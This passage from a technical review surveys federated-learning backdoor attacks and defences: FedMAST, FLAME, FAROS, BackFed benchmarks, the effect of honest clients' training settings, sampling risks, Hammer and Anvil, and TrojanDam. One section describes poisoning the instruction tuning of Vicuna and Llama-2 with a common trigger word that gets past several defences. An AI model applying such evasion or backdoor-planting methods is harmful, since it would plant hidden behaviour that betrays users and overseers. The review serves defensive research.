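| 3DFed | 3 | FLAME | 85.3% | 1.2% | 9.8% |

Main-task accuracy under FedMAST was between 94% and 96%. In a separate series with LGA, backdoor accuracy was 3.1% with three malicious clients per round and 8.2% with five, when honest clients were no longer the majority.

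Combining signals helped against LGA. Only 1–2% of LGA's updates exceeded each of the three main thresholds, but 89% exceeded the spectral drift threshold. Removing the spectral drift score raised backdoor accuracy from 1.2% to 24.1%. Against 3DFed, the other three scores caught every update, while spectral drift caught none.

Subramanian and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, CovertLayers, which uses models trained on the attacker's own data to imitate the size and direction of honest updates. Under this attack, backdoor accuracy was 26% with FLAME and 1% with FedMAST. However, at least 99.8% of CovertLayers updates exceeded each of FedMAST's three main thresholds, so the attack failed to hide from them. LGA hid much better, although it was not designed against FedMAST. An attack that combined LGA with an attempt to keep spectral drift low would be a harder test, which the researchers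 leave to future work.

The main drawback of these defences is that they reject honest updates. In a normal distribution, a value exceeds the median by three standard deviations about once in 740 cases, yet FedMAST rejected 4–24% of honest updates. Its spectral rule probably contributes, because it sets the threshold at the 85th percentile of the clients' scores, with a minimum of 0.5, so up to 15% of clients can exceed it even if none is malicious. Thresholds computed from the data can also exclude the same honest clients repeatedly. Under LGA, the server rejected five honest clients 83% of the time, although their mix of classes was similar to everyone else's.

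FedMAST's main experiments began with a record of 50 rounds without attacks, an advantage similar to BaFFLe's clean warm-up. In one test without this record, a constrain-and-scale attacker was active from the start. The server accepted its updates in the first two rounds, when backdoor accuracy reached about 20%, and rejected all 98 that followed. The researchers did not repeat this test with LGA, against which removing the history components lowered the share of malicious updates caught from 99.7% to 67.5%.

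### The constants that remain

None of these methods is free of parameters. The table lists the main constants, with values where the papers report them.

| Method | What it computes from the updates | Constants it keeps | Extra work for clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Cluster, clipping bound, amount of noise | Cluster of more than half the clients; median as the bound; noise factor (0.001 in Subramanian and colleagues' tests) | None |
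| SPMC | Each client's weight | Rule that turns similarity into weight; criterion for projecting a gradient | Checks and corrects gradients |
| FedSurrogate | Most informative layers, trusted group, readmission cutoff | Five layers; cap $\zeta=0.4$; weights of 0.7 for readmitted and 0.3 for repaired updates; outlier factor of 1.5; a fixed set of layers for scoring | None |
| FAROS | Power used to magnify differences, core group | $\varphi_{\max}$, $\kappa$, core size $l$, number of accepted updates $m$ | None |
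| FedMAST | Thresholds for each signal, historical reference | Multiplier of 3; two-of-three rule; at least five accepted clients where possible; 20-round history; 85th percentile and minimum of 0.5 for spectral drift; running-average factor of 0.7; cluster-distance ratio of 1.5; drift limit of 0.3 | None |

FedMAST has the longest list of settings, with 24, but there is better evidence that its values transfer. Subramanian and colleagues chose them once and kept them for all attacks. The same implementation held backdoor accuracy to 0.2% or less on two datasets of handwritten characters, with one attack tested on each. On CIFAR-10 under LGA, backdoor accuracy stayed between 1.7% and 2.2% as $\alpha$ varied from 0.3 to 0.7, although false rejections rose to as much as 29%. FAROS has only four constants in the table, but its experimental section reports neither their values nor any test of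 changing them.

Unlike Krum, most of these methods do not require an estimate of the number of attackers. FAROS still partly depends on one, because the number of updates the server accepts, $m$, should not exceed the number of honest clients. FLAME and FedSurrogate need no estimate, but both require a group of more than half the clients to be similar.

Only SPMC and FLVoogd require honest clients to do anything beyond ordinary training. FLAME, FedSurrogate, FAROS and FedMAST only compare updates. They are easier to deploy because they need no new software on every device, but they do not work with ordinary secure aggregation. With FedMAST, the server must also recognise each client from one round to the next, and an attacker who returned under a new identity would start with no record of spectral drift.

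## Ordinary training settings change how strong attacks and defences look, 2025

Defences that compute their thresholds from client updates still depend on honest clients' training settings, because the learning rate and the number of local epochs affect how large the updates are. The same settings also affect how quickly honest training erases a backdoor. In September 2025, Lachnit and Karame published measurements of these effects.

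They first examined the settings used in earlier work. They started with 182 papers on federated attacks and defences from leading conferences between 2019 and 2024, and kept the 15 that proposed a new backdoor attack on a classification task and had public code. Honest clients used a momentum of 0.9 in 13 of these papers and trained for two local epochs in 12. Their other settings varied much more, with fixed learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 32 to 128. The attackers' settings varied even more, with 1 to 15 local epochs, which suggests that researchers had tuned the attackers more carefully than the honest clients.

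### A3FL, Chameleon and the lifespan of a backdoor

Two of the 15 attacks, A3FL and Chameleon, aim to keep a backdoor working after the attacker has left. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023, not the Zhang group that developed FLIP) does this by adapting the trigger. A malicious client simulates a global model that has learned to ignore the trigger, then looks for a trigger that works on both the simulated model and the current one. The idea is that a trigger that survives deliberate unlearning should also survive ordinary training by honest clients.

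In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) studied which of the honest clients' images erase a backdoor. They planted one that made a model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds, then removed one class of images at a time from those clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed the other car images and faded sooner when they removed the bird images, while removing other classes made little difference. Their attack therefore trains the model to represent poisoned images more like the target class and less like their original class. Dai and Li report that its backdoors last 1.2 to 4 times as long as those of earlier attacks.

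They define lifespan as

$$L(\gamma) = \max\{t : \text{backdoor accuracy in round } t > \gamma\} - t_0 ,$$

where $t_0$ is the last round of the attack and $\gamma$ is a threshold, usually 50%. This formula uses the last round above the threshold, even if backdoor accuracy was below it for most of the time. Suppose an attack ends in round 1,200 and backdoor accuracy drops below 50% after 14 rounds, but briefly reaches 51% in round 1,600. The lifespan is then 400, not 14. It also can't exceed the number of rounds that the researchers keep training, and a backdoor that works 45% of the time has a lifespan of zero.

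In A3FL's published code, the honest clients' learning rate drops to 0.002 just as the attack begins, so they correct the model more slowly from then on. Lachnit and Karame reran the attack with a constant learning rate of 0.02 for honest clients and changed nothing else. Average backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%, and the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%. Main-task accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%, so there can be a good reason to use a low rate late in training, even though it also helps preserve the backdoor.

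### Why the honest learning rate limits an attack

Lachnit and Karame treat the clients as two groups, one honest and one malicious, each with its own loss. Let $p$ be the malicious share, $\eta_h$ and $\eta_m$ the two learning rates, and $F_h$ and $F_m$ the losses. If every client takes one step per round, then

$$G^{t+1} = G^t - (1-p)\,\eta_h\nabla F_h(G^t) - p\,\eta_m\nabla F_m(G^t).$$

If the two gradients are equally long and point in opposite directions, the malicious part dominates only when

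$$\frac{\eta_m}{\eta_h} > \frac{1-p}{p} .$$

With 10% attackers, the malicious learning rate must be more than nine times the honest one. Attackers therefore need a rate above 0.45 when honest clients use 0.05, and above 4.5 when honest clients use 0.5. Neural-network training usually breaks down at rates as high as 4.5, which may be why a higher honest rate limits the attack even when attackers can choose their own. In the later experiments, malicious rates that were too high made training collapse under two of the four attacks.

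Attackers usually need a smaller advantage than this, because the two gradients conflict only partly. The malicious share also varies from round to round when the server samples clients. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, about a quarter of rounds include at least two attackers. With exactly two, the required ratio drops from nine to four.

Lachnit and Karame's second reason for the effect is that a high learning rate can act as regularisation, which encourages the model to learn general features instead of memorising individual examples. They extended the formula to include momentum, repeated local steps and weight decay, then tested it on a tiny network with two inputs. In each case, strengthening honest training or its regularisation also made the backdoor harder to learn.

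### Five settings and four attacks

The main experiments used A3FL, Chameleon and two attacks from 2024, DarkFed and FCBA. In DarkFed, malicious clients have no data from the real task, so they train on synthetic data. FCBA extends the distributed backdoor attack by also training on combinations of the trigger's parts.

The model was ResNet20, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. The server picked ten clients per round, and 10% of the 100 were malicious. The data was mildly non-IID, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. Each attack began in round 1,000, when the model had nearly converged, and lasted 200 rounds. Training then continued for 4,000 rounds without attackers.

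The researchers varied one setting at a time, for both honest and malicious clients. The table shows how many percentage points the highest backdoor accuracy the attacker could reach fell. The last column shows how much the longest lifespan across the four attacks fell.

| Honest setting | Change | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 | 87–100% |
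| Local epochs | 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 | Over 91% |
| Batch size | 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Training collapsed in some runs | Over 70% |
| Momentum | 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 | 47–85% |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 | 62–100% |

More epochs and smaller batches give honest clients more training steps per round. A client with 500 images takes 14 steps in two passes with full batches of 64, and 150 steps in ten passes with full batches of 32. For A3FL, Chameleon and DarkFed, changing the number of epochs altered main-task accuracy by less than three points, and changing the batch size altered it by less than one. A learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same main-task accuracy as 0.05. Raising momentum to 0.99 had a much larger effect, lowering main-task accuracy by up to 24.8 points.

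Weight decay had little effect on A3FL and Chameleon during the attack but greatly shortened their lifespans. The analysis behind FL-WBC suggests a possible reason. A backdoor can persist in weights that honest gradients barely change, but weight decay shrinks every weight at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1, 14 steps per round and no other gradient, a weight keeps 87% of its value after 1,000 rounds if the decay is 0.0001, and 25% if it is 0.001. This calculation ignores momentum and any decline in the learning rate.

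A regression across the experiments gave similar results for most settings. Learning rate and number of epochs had statistically significant effects both during and after the attack, while batch size and weight decay had significant effects only after it. Momentum had no significant effect, although published papers agree on it more than on any other setting. The regression explained less than a fifth of the variation, so it predicts individual attacks poorly.

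The learning-rate effect also appeared on other models and data. Under the FCBA attack, raising honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest backdoor accuracy by 39.9 points on MobileNetV2 and 44.4 points on VGG17, both larger networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the highest backdoor accuracy fell by 19.5 points, but main-task accuracy also fell by up to 20.8 points.

### Recommended settings against attackers who adapt

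The server sends the honest settings to all clients before training, so attackers can adjust their own in response. Lachnit and Karame tested two such attackers. One chose the best malicious value for each setting separately, and the other, stronger attacker searched all the settings together.

The researchers then compared 24 combinations of training settings for honest clients and kept those that no other combination beat on both main-task accuracy and backdoor accuracy. From these they recommended a learning rate of 0.15 that falls by 0.1% per round, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, ten local epochs and batches of 32.

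The table compares the settings from the original attack papers with these recommendations. Under the recommended settings, the stronger adaptive attacker maximised backdoor accuracy without trying to protect main-task accuracy. Bulyan is a server defence that selects updates with a rule such as Krum, then, for each weight, averages the values nearest the median.

| Attack | Server defence | Backdoor accuracy, original | Backdoor accuracy, recommended | Lifespan, original | Lifespan, recommended |
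|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | None | 95.6% | 85.3% | 1,000 | 3 |
| A3FL | FoolsGold | 95.0% | 72.8% | 994 | 8 |
| A3FL | Multi-Krum | 83.1% | 57.4% | 354 | 0 |
| A3FL | Krum | 15.7% | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Chameleon | None | 72.3% | 12.3% | 312 | 0 |
| Chameleon | FoolsGold | 71.5% | 11.6% | 383 | 0 |
| Chameleon | Bulyan | 9.5% | 27.3% | 0 | 0 |
| FCBA | None | 52.6% | 3.4% | 237 | 0 |

The paper's best-known figure is a 98.6% reduction in the lifespan of the A3FL backdoor, from 1,000 rounds to 14, with no server defence. Main-task accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The figure comes from a version of the adaptive attacker that tried to keep this loss within five points. Training stopped 1,000 rounds after the attack, so the original backdoor may have lasted longer and the true reduction may be larger.

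A3FL still worked well while the attackers were present, with backdoor accuracy of about 75% in the version with the 14-round lifespan and 85% when the attacker ignored main-task accuracy. The recommended settings therefore help the model recover from A3FL but do little against an attacker who keeps participating.

The new training settings were much more effective against the Chameleon attack. With FoolsGold, a defence that reduces the influence of clients with similar updates, backdoor accuracy fell by 59.9 points to 11.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. It fell by 60.0 points without FoolsGold, so the new settings account for practically all of the improvement.

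FCBA's backdoor accuracy was low because the attacker's enlarged updates had made the whole model useless. Main-task accuracy during the attack was only 11.6%. Lachnit and Karame report that, with no server defence, the recommended settings lowered backdoor accuracy by an average of 31.3 points across the four attacks. Excluding FCBA, the average is about 25 points.

Backdoor accuracy rose in two rows of the table. The researchers attribute such cases to malicious clients using better settings than in the original papers, which would mean that the original tests overstated the defences. But the honest clients' settings changed at the same time, so these results do not separate the effects of the two changes. Main-task accuracy under Krum also dropped from 73.8% to 55.2% in the A3FL test, so settings that suit plain averaging can be a bad choice for another aggregation rule.

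The recommended settings also require more computation from clients than the paper suggests. Each selected client trained for ten epochs per round instead of two. Without an attack, the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247, so the total training per client slot was 1,640 epochs instead of 494, about 3.3 times as much. The drop in rounds, which Lachnit and Karame cite as evidence of little or no extra computation, reduces communication by a third.

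### When clients choose different settings

Honest clients also need to use compatible settings. In a separate test, Lachnit and Karame had each client choose its learning rate, momentum, weight decay, number of epochs and batch size at random before training. They tested two attacks (A3FL and Chameleon) with three server rules (plain averaging, Bulyan and FoolsGold). In four of the six runs, training failed to converge and main-task accuracy stayed below 25%.

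The researchers attribute this to excessive differences between the updates. Suppose two clients each hold 500 images. One uses a learning rate of 0.5, 20 epochs and batches of 32, while the other uses 0.05, two epochs and batches of 128. The first takes 300 steps and the second takes six. If their gradients were equally long and kept the same direction, the first client would move the model 500 times as far. The average would then mostly reflect the clients with the most aggressive settings, and the next round might have a different mix of clients.

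All six runs included an attack, so attackers may have contributed to the failures. The test also used random values for all five settings at once, so it doesn't show whether training would fail if a few clients with slow devices did five epochs instead of ten.

### What this means for defences without parameters

Plain averaging has no threshold and needs no estimate of the number of attackers. In the Chameleon tests, backdoor accuracy under plain averaging was 72% with one group of training settings and 12% with another, although the attacker was better tuned in the second case. A researcher could add a useless check to the second system and report that a defence with no parameters had held Chameleon's backdoor accuracy to 12%. A comparison with an undefended system trained in the same way would show that the check had no effect.

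Such a comparison is necessary but not sufficient, because a defence may work only with the settings used in its tests. BaFFLe's honest clients trained for two local epochs and CrowdGuard's for ten. To show that a defence's results do not depend on training hyperparameters, researchers would need to test it with several learning rates and numbers of local epochs for honest clients.

Careful training also cannot replace a defence that needs no tuning. Lachnit and Karame found their recommended values by simulating known attacks on CIFAR-10, and they acknowledge the exact values may differ for other models. The best choice can also depend on the defence. With no server defence and the simpler adaptive attacker, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 16 lowered average backdoor accuracy by a further 5.4 points and raised main-task accuracy by 16.3 points.

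The study covers only image classification and four server-side defences (Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FoolsGold). It does not test client voting, and how these settings would affect it is hard to predict. Stronger honest training could weaken a backdoor before validating clients see the model. It could also leave fewer side effects for those clients to notice, or make clean models' errors fluctuate more.

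A setting can have opposite effects in different attacks. In *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large model by training two small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. The rank is the dimension the two matrices share. In a $768\times768$ layer, rank 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

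Vuillod and colleagues fine-tuned an image model with 86 million weights on satellite pictures. Five of the 100 clients were malicious and could attack for 30 rounds. A3FL's backdoor accuracy stayed above 60% until round 400 at rank 32, but only until round 90 at rank 8. The backdoor took longer to plant at the lower rank, so the attack ended before the backdoor was fully established. When attackers had enough time to plant it fully, the researchers found that lower ranks made it last longer. A defender who lowered the rank after seeing only the short attack could therefore help the backdoor from a longer attack persist.

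### BackFed compares methods under common settings

Dao and colleagues released BackFed in July 2025 to make comparisons fairer. In its standard CIFAR-10 test, the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, and 10% of clients are malicious. A malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 images in each batch whenever the server picks it. Each defence runs for 300 clean rounds before the attack, because a server rule can change the updates that clients later produce. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without attackers.

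The team also checked published code and found that most attacks added the trigger after normalising the image, although a real attacker would have to add it before. Neurotoxin's code used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor. A3FL's code limited the values of poisoned images to between −2 and 2. Dao and colleagues say the range should be 0 to 1, and changing it weakened the attack significantly. However, the wider range would be reasonable if the code rescaled images by their mean and standard deviation. If the range is an error and Lachnit and Karame copied it into their own framework, their A3FL figures are also too high.

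Tests under common conditions show more clearly how much a result depends on the type of attack. With a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, Krum held backdoor accuracy to 5.1% when attackers took part repeatedly. Backdoor accuracy rose to 75.8% when they all sent enlarged updates in a single round, because those updates were close to one another and Krum tended to select one of them. With FLAME, backdoor accuracy was 84.2% in the repeated attack, and only 11.5% of malicious updates were detected. FLAME had performed far better in Abacha and colleagues' tests, which used other attacks and fewer clients.

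Even a benchmark has to choose training settings. One of BackFed's is the global learning rate, which scales the server's step. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate let attackers plant a backdoor faster but also helped honest clients remove it faster. They used 0.1 for every defence that has this setting, although they recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise. These are their results for the repeated attack with a fixed trigger:

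| Server rule | Backdoor accuracy, last 30 attack rounds | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 263 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 127 |
| Median | 59.5% | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 20 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 30 |

The median looks far better than plain averaging when judged by backdoor lifespan, although backdoor accuracy during the attack was about the same. FoolsGold looks worse than no defence on accuracy during the attack but much better on lifespan. A difference in the global learning rate could produce this pattern. If the server applied only a tenth of the update under plain averaging and clipping but all of it under the other rules, the model would learn and forget the backdoor more slowly under plain averaging and clipping. The paper does not specify exactly which rules used the 0.1 rate.

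In a later version of the paper, Dao and colleagues add that most attacks need so much training time that a server could hinder them by setting a deadline. Vuillod and colleagues found that A3FL took more than 20 times as long as simpler attacks in their tests. However, if honest clients train for ten local epochs, the deadline would have to be later, which would give attackers more time.

The two studies disagree most about FoolsGold. Lachnit and Karame recommend it as a good companion to their settings, with a main-task accuracy of 85.5% during the A3FL attack. When Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch with FoolsGold and no attacker, main-task accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. In their A3FL test on CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy under FoolsGold reached 100% and the backdoor's lifespan was 126 rounds. Dao and colleagues used a larger network and more strongly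 non-IID data, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, compared with 0.9 in Lachnit and Karame's study. Data that differ more between clients should make honest clients look less like sybils, so this difference probably doesn't explain FoolsGold's poor result. A difference in the code or the training settings is more plausible, but neither paper tests this.

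## How much protection depends on which clients take part, 2025–2026

Even when all honest clients use good training settings, a defence can work in one round and fail in the next because the server selects different clients each time. Most of the defences described so far need a majority of the selected clients to be honest, and a round can lack that majority even when most clients overall are honest.

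### How often a draw goes wrong

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random. The number of attackers in the draw follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

$$P(k\text{ attackers}) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}} .$$

Each round's draw of ten clients contains two attackers on average. About 11% of rounds contain four or more, and about 2.5% contain five or more, which leaves honest clients without a majority. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance of at least one round without an honest majority is $1-0.9745^{100}$, or about 92%.

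Voting schemes can fail before that point because honest voters also make mistakes. If a fifth of the honest voters vote wrongly, BaFFLe's quorum tolerates three attackers among ten voters but not four, so about one round in nine is unsafe. The attackers also need a client among those training in that round, but they usually have one, since 90% of draws of ten clients contain at least one attacker.

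*CrowdGuard* assumes an honest majority both overall and in each round. An appendix considers validators drawn from 1,000 clients and calls the risk of a malicious majority negligible with fewer than 50 validators, provided the malicious share is small. The same formula shows how much depends on that condition:

| Malicious share overall | Malicious majority, 10 drawn from 100 | Malicious majority, 50 drawn from 1,000 |
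|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | Below 0.0001% |
| 30% | 3.9% | Below 0.1% |
| 40% | 15% | About 5% |
| 45% | 25% | About 19% |

In CrowdGuard's main experiment, 45% of clients were malicious and every client voted, so honest voters were always the majority. If 50 voters were instead drawn at random from 1,000 clients with the same malicious share, attackers would outnumber honest voters in almost one round in five.

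Selecting more validating clients also increases the amount of data the server sends. With BaFFLe's uncompressed history of about 200 MB, the server would send 10 GB per round to 50 validating clients, compared with 2 GB to ten.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that random client selection did not stop their backdoor attack when 20% of clients were malicious, so random selection is not a defence in itself.

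### Clients that do not answer

These calculations assume that every selected client responds. Phones go offline, though, while an attacker can keep its own clients connected.

When a server needs a fixed number of objections to reject a model, a missing vote has the same effect as a vote to accept. For example, a server might require five objections from ten voters, two of whom are malicious. If the eight honest voters each err a fifth of the time, a poisoned model receives 6.4 objections on average and the server usually rejects it. If three honest voters are offline, the average falls to four and the server usually accepts the model.

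The server could instead count missing votes as objections, but then five offline clients could block any model. It could also set the quorum at half the votes it receives. With four honest voters missing, the quorum would be three objections out of six votes. A clean model would draw 2.8 objections on average and a poisoned one 3.2, so the rule barely works. With five missing, the averages are 2.6 for the clean model and 2.4 for the poisoned one, and no quorum can separate them.

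Replacing clients that fail to answer keeps the number of votes at ten but doesn't restore the original mix of honest and malicious clients. If all 20 malicious clients are available but only 40 of the 80 honest ones are, the server draws from 60 clients, a third of them malicious. Five or more attackers then appear in about 19% of rounds instead of 2.5%. A server that estimates its risk from the list of registered clients would underestimate it.

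### Averages can hide the worst-affected clients

Researchers usually report backdoor accuracy as one number for the whole system. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, measured it separately for each honest client, using that client's own model and test data. They then ranked clients by the sum of backdoor accuracy and clean accuracy. These are their results for a coordinated attack on FEMNIST with 3,400 clients:

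| Honest clients | Backdoor accuracy | Similarity to the attackers' label mix |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98.5% | 0.95 |
| Next 24% | 67.1% | 0.91 |
| Next 25% | 58.2% | 0.90 |
| Remaining half | 31.6% | 0.85 |

The average over all four groups is about 47%, less than half the figure for the top group.

Ranking clients by backdoor accuracy accounts for some of the spread, and so does luck, since each client had only about 36 test images on average. But if every client had a true rate of 47%, luck would lift the top 1% to only about 70%, well short of 98.5%. The spread also appears to have a real cause, based on the last column. Lai and colleagues found that clients were more exposed when their mix of classes resembled that of the attackers' pooled data, and they argue that these clients' honest updates point in directions closer to the malicious ones.

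When a backdoor affects some clients more than others, an average can make a defence look better than it is. With only 0.5% of clients malicious, the attack's average success rate across all honest clients was lower, but among the most affected quarter it was still about 86%, averaged over the datasets and robust training methods tested.

A vote can also miss this problem. If a model behaves suspiciously only on the data of a quarter of the voters, at most a quarter will have grounds to object, so the model will pass a vote with a quorum of half.

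### Honest clients can carry the poison

Honest clients can also spread a backdoor. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a case in which every client follows the protocol but some have unknowingly collected poisoned data. (This is not the Zhao behind the 2019 client-testing scheme.) Instruction tuning trains a language model on example requests and answers. Clients may take these from public or crowd-sourced collections, so an attacker only has to get poisoned examples into those collections.

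Ten clients fine-tuned two open language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, on question-answering data. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread across the clients, backdoor accuracy was between 93% and 99.5%. With 2% poisoned, it was above 70%. The trigger could be an ordinary word such as "Firstly".

Spreading a backdoor thinly across clients works because averaging preserves whatever the updates have in common. Suppose a backdoor needs one weight to rise by 0.02. If one malicious client among ten sends +0.20 and the others send zero, it stands out. If all ten send +0.02, the average is the same, but there is no outlier to remove.

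Zhao and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. They estimate the backdoor's direction from the difference between the average updates of affected and clean clients. They split the global update into the part along that direction and the rest, and divide the squared length of the first part by that of the second. For an update of (3, 4) and a backdoor direction of (1, 0), the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56. The ratio peaked when about half the clients were affected. The researchers attribute the fall beyond that point to a poorer estimate of the direction from fewer clean clients, rather than to a weaker backdoor. A server can't use the ratio for detection because calculating it requires knowing which clients have poisoned data.

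They tested three defences: Krum, FreqFed (which compares the frequency components of updates) and FoundationFL (which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule such as the median). When fewer than half the clients were affected, Krum and FreqFed kept backdoor accuracy close to zero but lowered main-task accuracy by 1–2%. With FoundationFL, backdoor accuracy rose gradually even in this range. All three defences failed once more than half the clients were affected. The abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which is too strong for cases where fewer than half the clients were affected.

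The experiments are small, with one client making up a tenth of the system, and the main ones used IID data. Still, they imply that an "honest majority" must have clean data as well as good intentions, and a client can't easily verify that its data is clean.

The same problem would affect defences that rely on client participation. A validating client with poisoned examples in its test data would count the backdoor's output as correct, so a backdoored model could look more accurate than a clean one. SPMC's gradient correction was meant for clients with tampered data, but it works by comparing each client with the others. If most of the others have the same poisoned data, the comparison includes the backdoor.

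### Hammer and Anvil adds trusted data at the server

A server can rely less on clients if it has some clean data of its own. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, combine a filter on client updates with fine-tuning on such data. They classify attacks by how far malicious updates lie, on average, from honest ones:

$$\delta = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\text{average honest update}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{average malicious update}] \,\big\rVert .$$

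Filters and robust averaging, the "anvil", work best when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious updates are then outliers. Fine-tuning, the "hammer", works best when $\delta$ is small, because it can remove a weak backdoor without damaging the rest of the model. If a filter stops every attack with $\delta$ above 4 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below 3, an attacker can evade both with $\delta = 3.5$. If fine-tuning works up to 5, the two ranges overlap and leave no gap. The researchers conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap completely.

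Combining two defences of the same kind leaves some attacks uncovered. For example, FLAME's clustering and clipping both target large deviations, and its added noise did not make up for this in the tests.

Fenaux and colleagues' fine-tuning method adapts super-fine-tuning, an earlier technique that uses a schedule of high and low learning rates to remove a backdoor. In federated models, the high rates often made the gradients explode and ruined the model, so their method limits the size of each gradient. On CIFAR-10, the server had 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the training set and slightly fewer than the average client held.

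The attackers in these tests were stronger than any real one is likely to be, because they knew the defence and its settings and saw all the honest updates before sending their own. Up to eight of the 20 clients were malicious. Multi-Metrics, in the table, scores updates on three distance measures and keeps the best 30%. Median of means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of those averages.

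| Filter | Attackers needed to break it alone | Attackers needed with fine-tuning | Backdoor accuracy with fine-tuning | Main-task accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

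The first three rows show accuracies with eight attackers, and the last two show accuracies with the number of attackers that defeated the combination. Fine-tuning without a filter failed against a single attacker, with a backdoor accuracy of 87.5%.

The paper describes the first three combinations as "undefeated", but the researchers apparently count a defence as broken only when backdoor accuracy passes 50%. With Multi-Metrics, the model still gave more than a third of triggered images the attacker's label. The same three combinations also kept backdoor accuracy below 50% on non-IID CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, where it ranged from 12% to 38%. Older attacks that did not adapt mostly reached a backdoor accuracy of 3–4%, but model replacement reached 21.7% against the Krum combination.

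With eight attackers, the three successful combinations also lowered main-task accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points from the 84.6% measured with no defence.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the filter plus fine-tuning, because both call for the largest $\delta$ that gets through. This holds only if distance determines how hard a backdoor is to remove. The analysis behind FL-WBC gives a reason to doubt that, since honest training can affect one change much more than another of the same size. Attacks such as A3FL and Chameleon aim for backdoors that survive honest training, but the experiments did not include them.

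The method replaces client effort with three other requirements. The server needs data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which might come from a trusted client, volunteers or a public source. It also still needs a majority of honest updates in each round, so the filter can fail if sampling happens to select too many attackers. Finally, the three successful filters inspect individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. Norm clipping would be easier to combine with secure aggregation by using range proofs, but it failed against four attackers among 20, even with fine-tuning.

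The limit on gradient size still has to be tuned, though Fenaux and colleagues found that the right value depends mainly on the number of clean examples and doesn't need to change when the filter does. They could also stop fine-tuning when clean accuracy peaked, without measuring the backdoor.

### TrojanDam hardens the model before clients receive it

In *TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), the server trains the weights that honest training barely changes, so that a backdoor has less unused capacity to occupy. It uses unrelated public images for this training and doesn't need data like the clients' own.

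At the start of each round, the server does the following:

1. It takes 800 public images from classes outside the main task, adds fresh random noise and assigns them random labels from the main task. The researchers call these flood data.
2. It takes 300 more public images and labels them with the current model's own predictions. These shadow data stand in for the clients' data, which the server can't see.
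3. It calculates gradients on both sets together and on the shadow data alone. It then selects the convolution kernels (small filters that detect image features) where the two differ most, up to 15% of the model's weights.
4. It trains only those kernels on both sets, with a penalty for moving far from the current model, and sends the result to the clients.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert W-G^t\rVert ,$$

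where $W$ is the model being trained and $\lambda$ is 0.8. When the updates come back, the server clips them to their average norm and averages them. It doesn't try to identify attackers.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients per round and mildly non-IID data ($\alpha=0.9$). Usually one malicious client took part in each of 600 rounds. The table includes BackdoorIndicator, an earlier defence by Dai and Li in which the server plants its own harmless backdoor to help detect malicious updates. A blended trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image.

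| Attack | Clipping only | BackdoorIndicator | TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended trigger, Neurotoxin | 79.5% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| Semantic trigger, Neurotoxin | 64.4% | 51.8% | 14.9% |
| Blended trigger, Chameleon | 78.9% | 40.8% | 22.6% |
| Optimised trigger (PFedBA), 100 rounds | 97.5% | 96.6% | 36.0% |
| Distributed backdoor, four of ten clients | 96.8% | 40.1% | 29.6% |

TrojanDam worked against a wider range of attacks, including semantic backdoors, than any other defence in the comparison. It was not always the most effective; for example, FoolsGold did better against the distributed attack, holding backdoor accuracy to 10.4%.

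Dai and colleagues also tested attackers who estimated which kernels the server would protect and left those kernels unchanged. Backdoor accuracy stayed between 14% and 20%. Against attackers who sent large updates, backdoor accuracy was 52.5% with hardening alone, 69.3% with clipping alone and 18.9% with both. Hardening needs only the global model, so it works with secure aggregation, but the server needs the length of each update to calculate the clipping bound.

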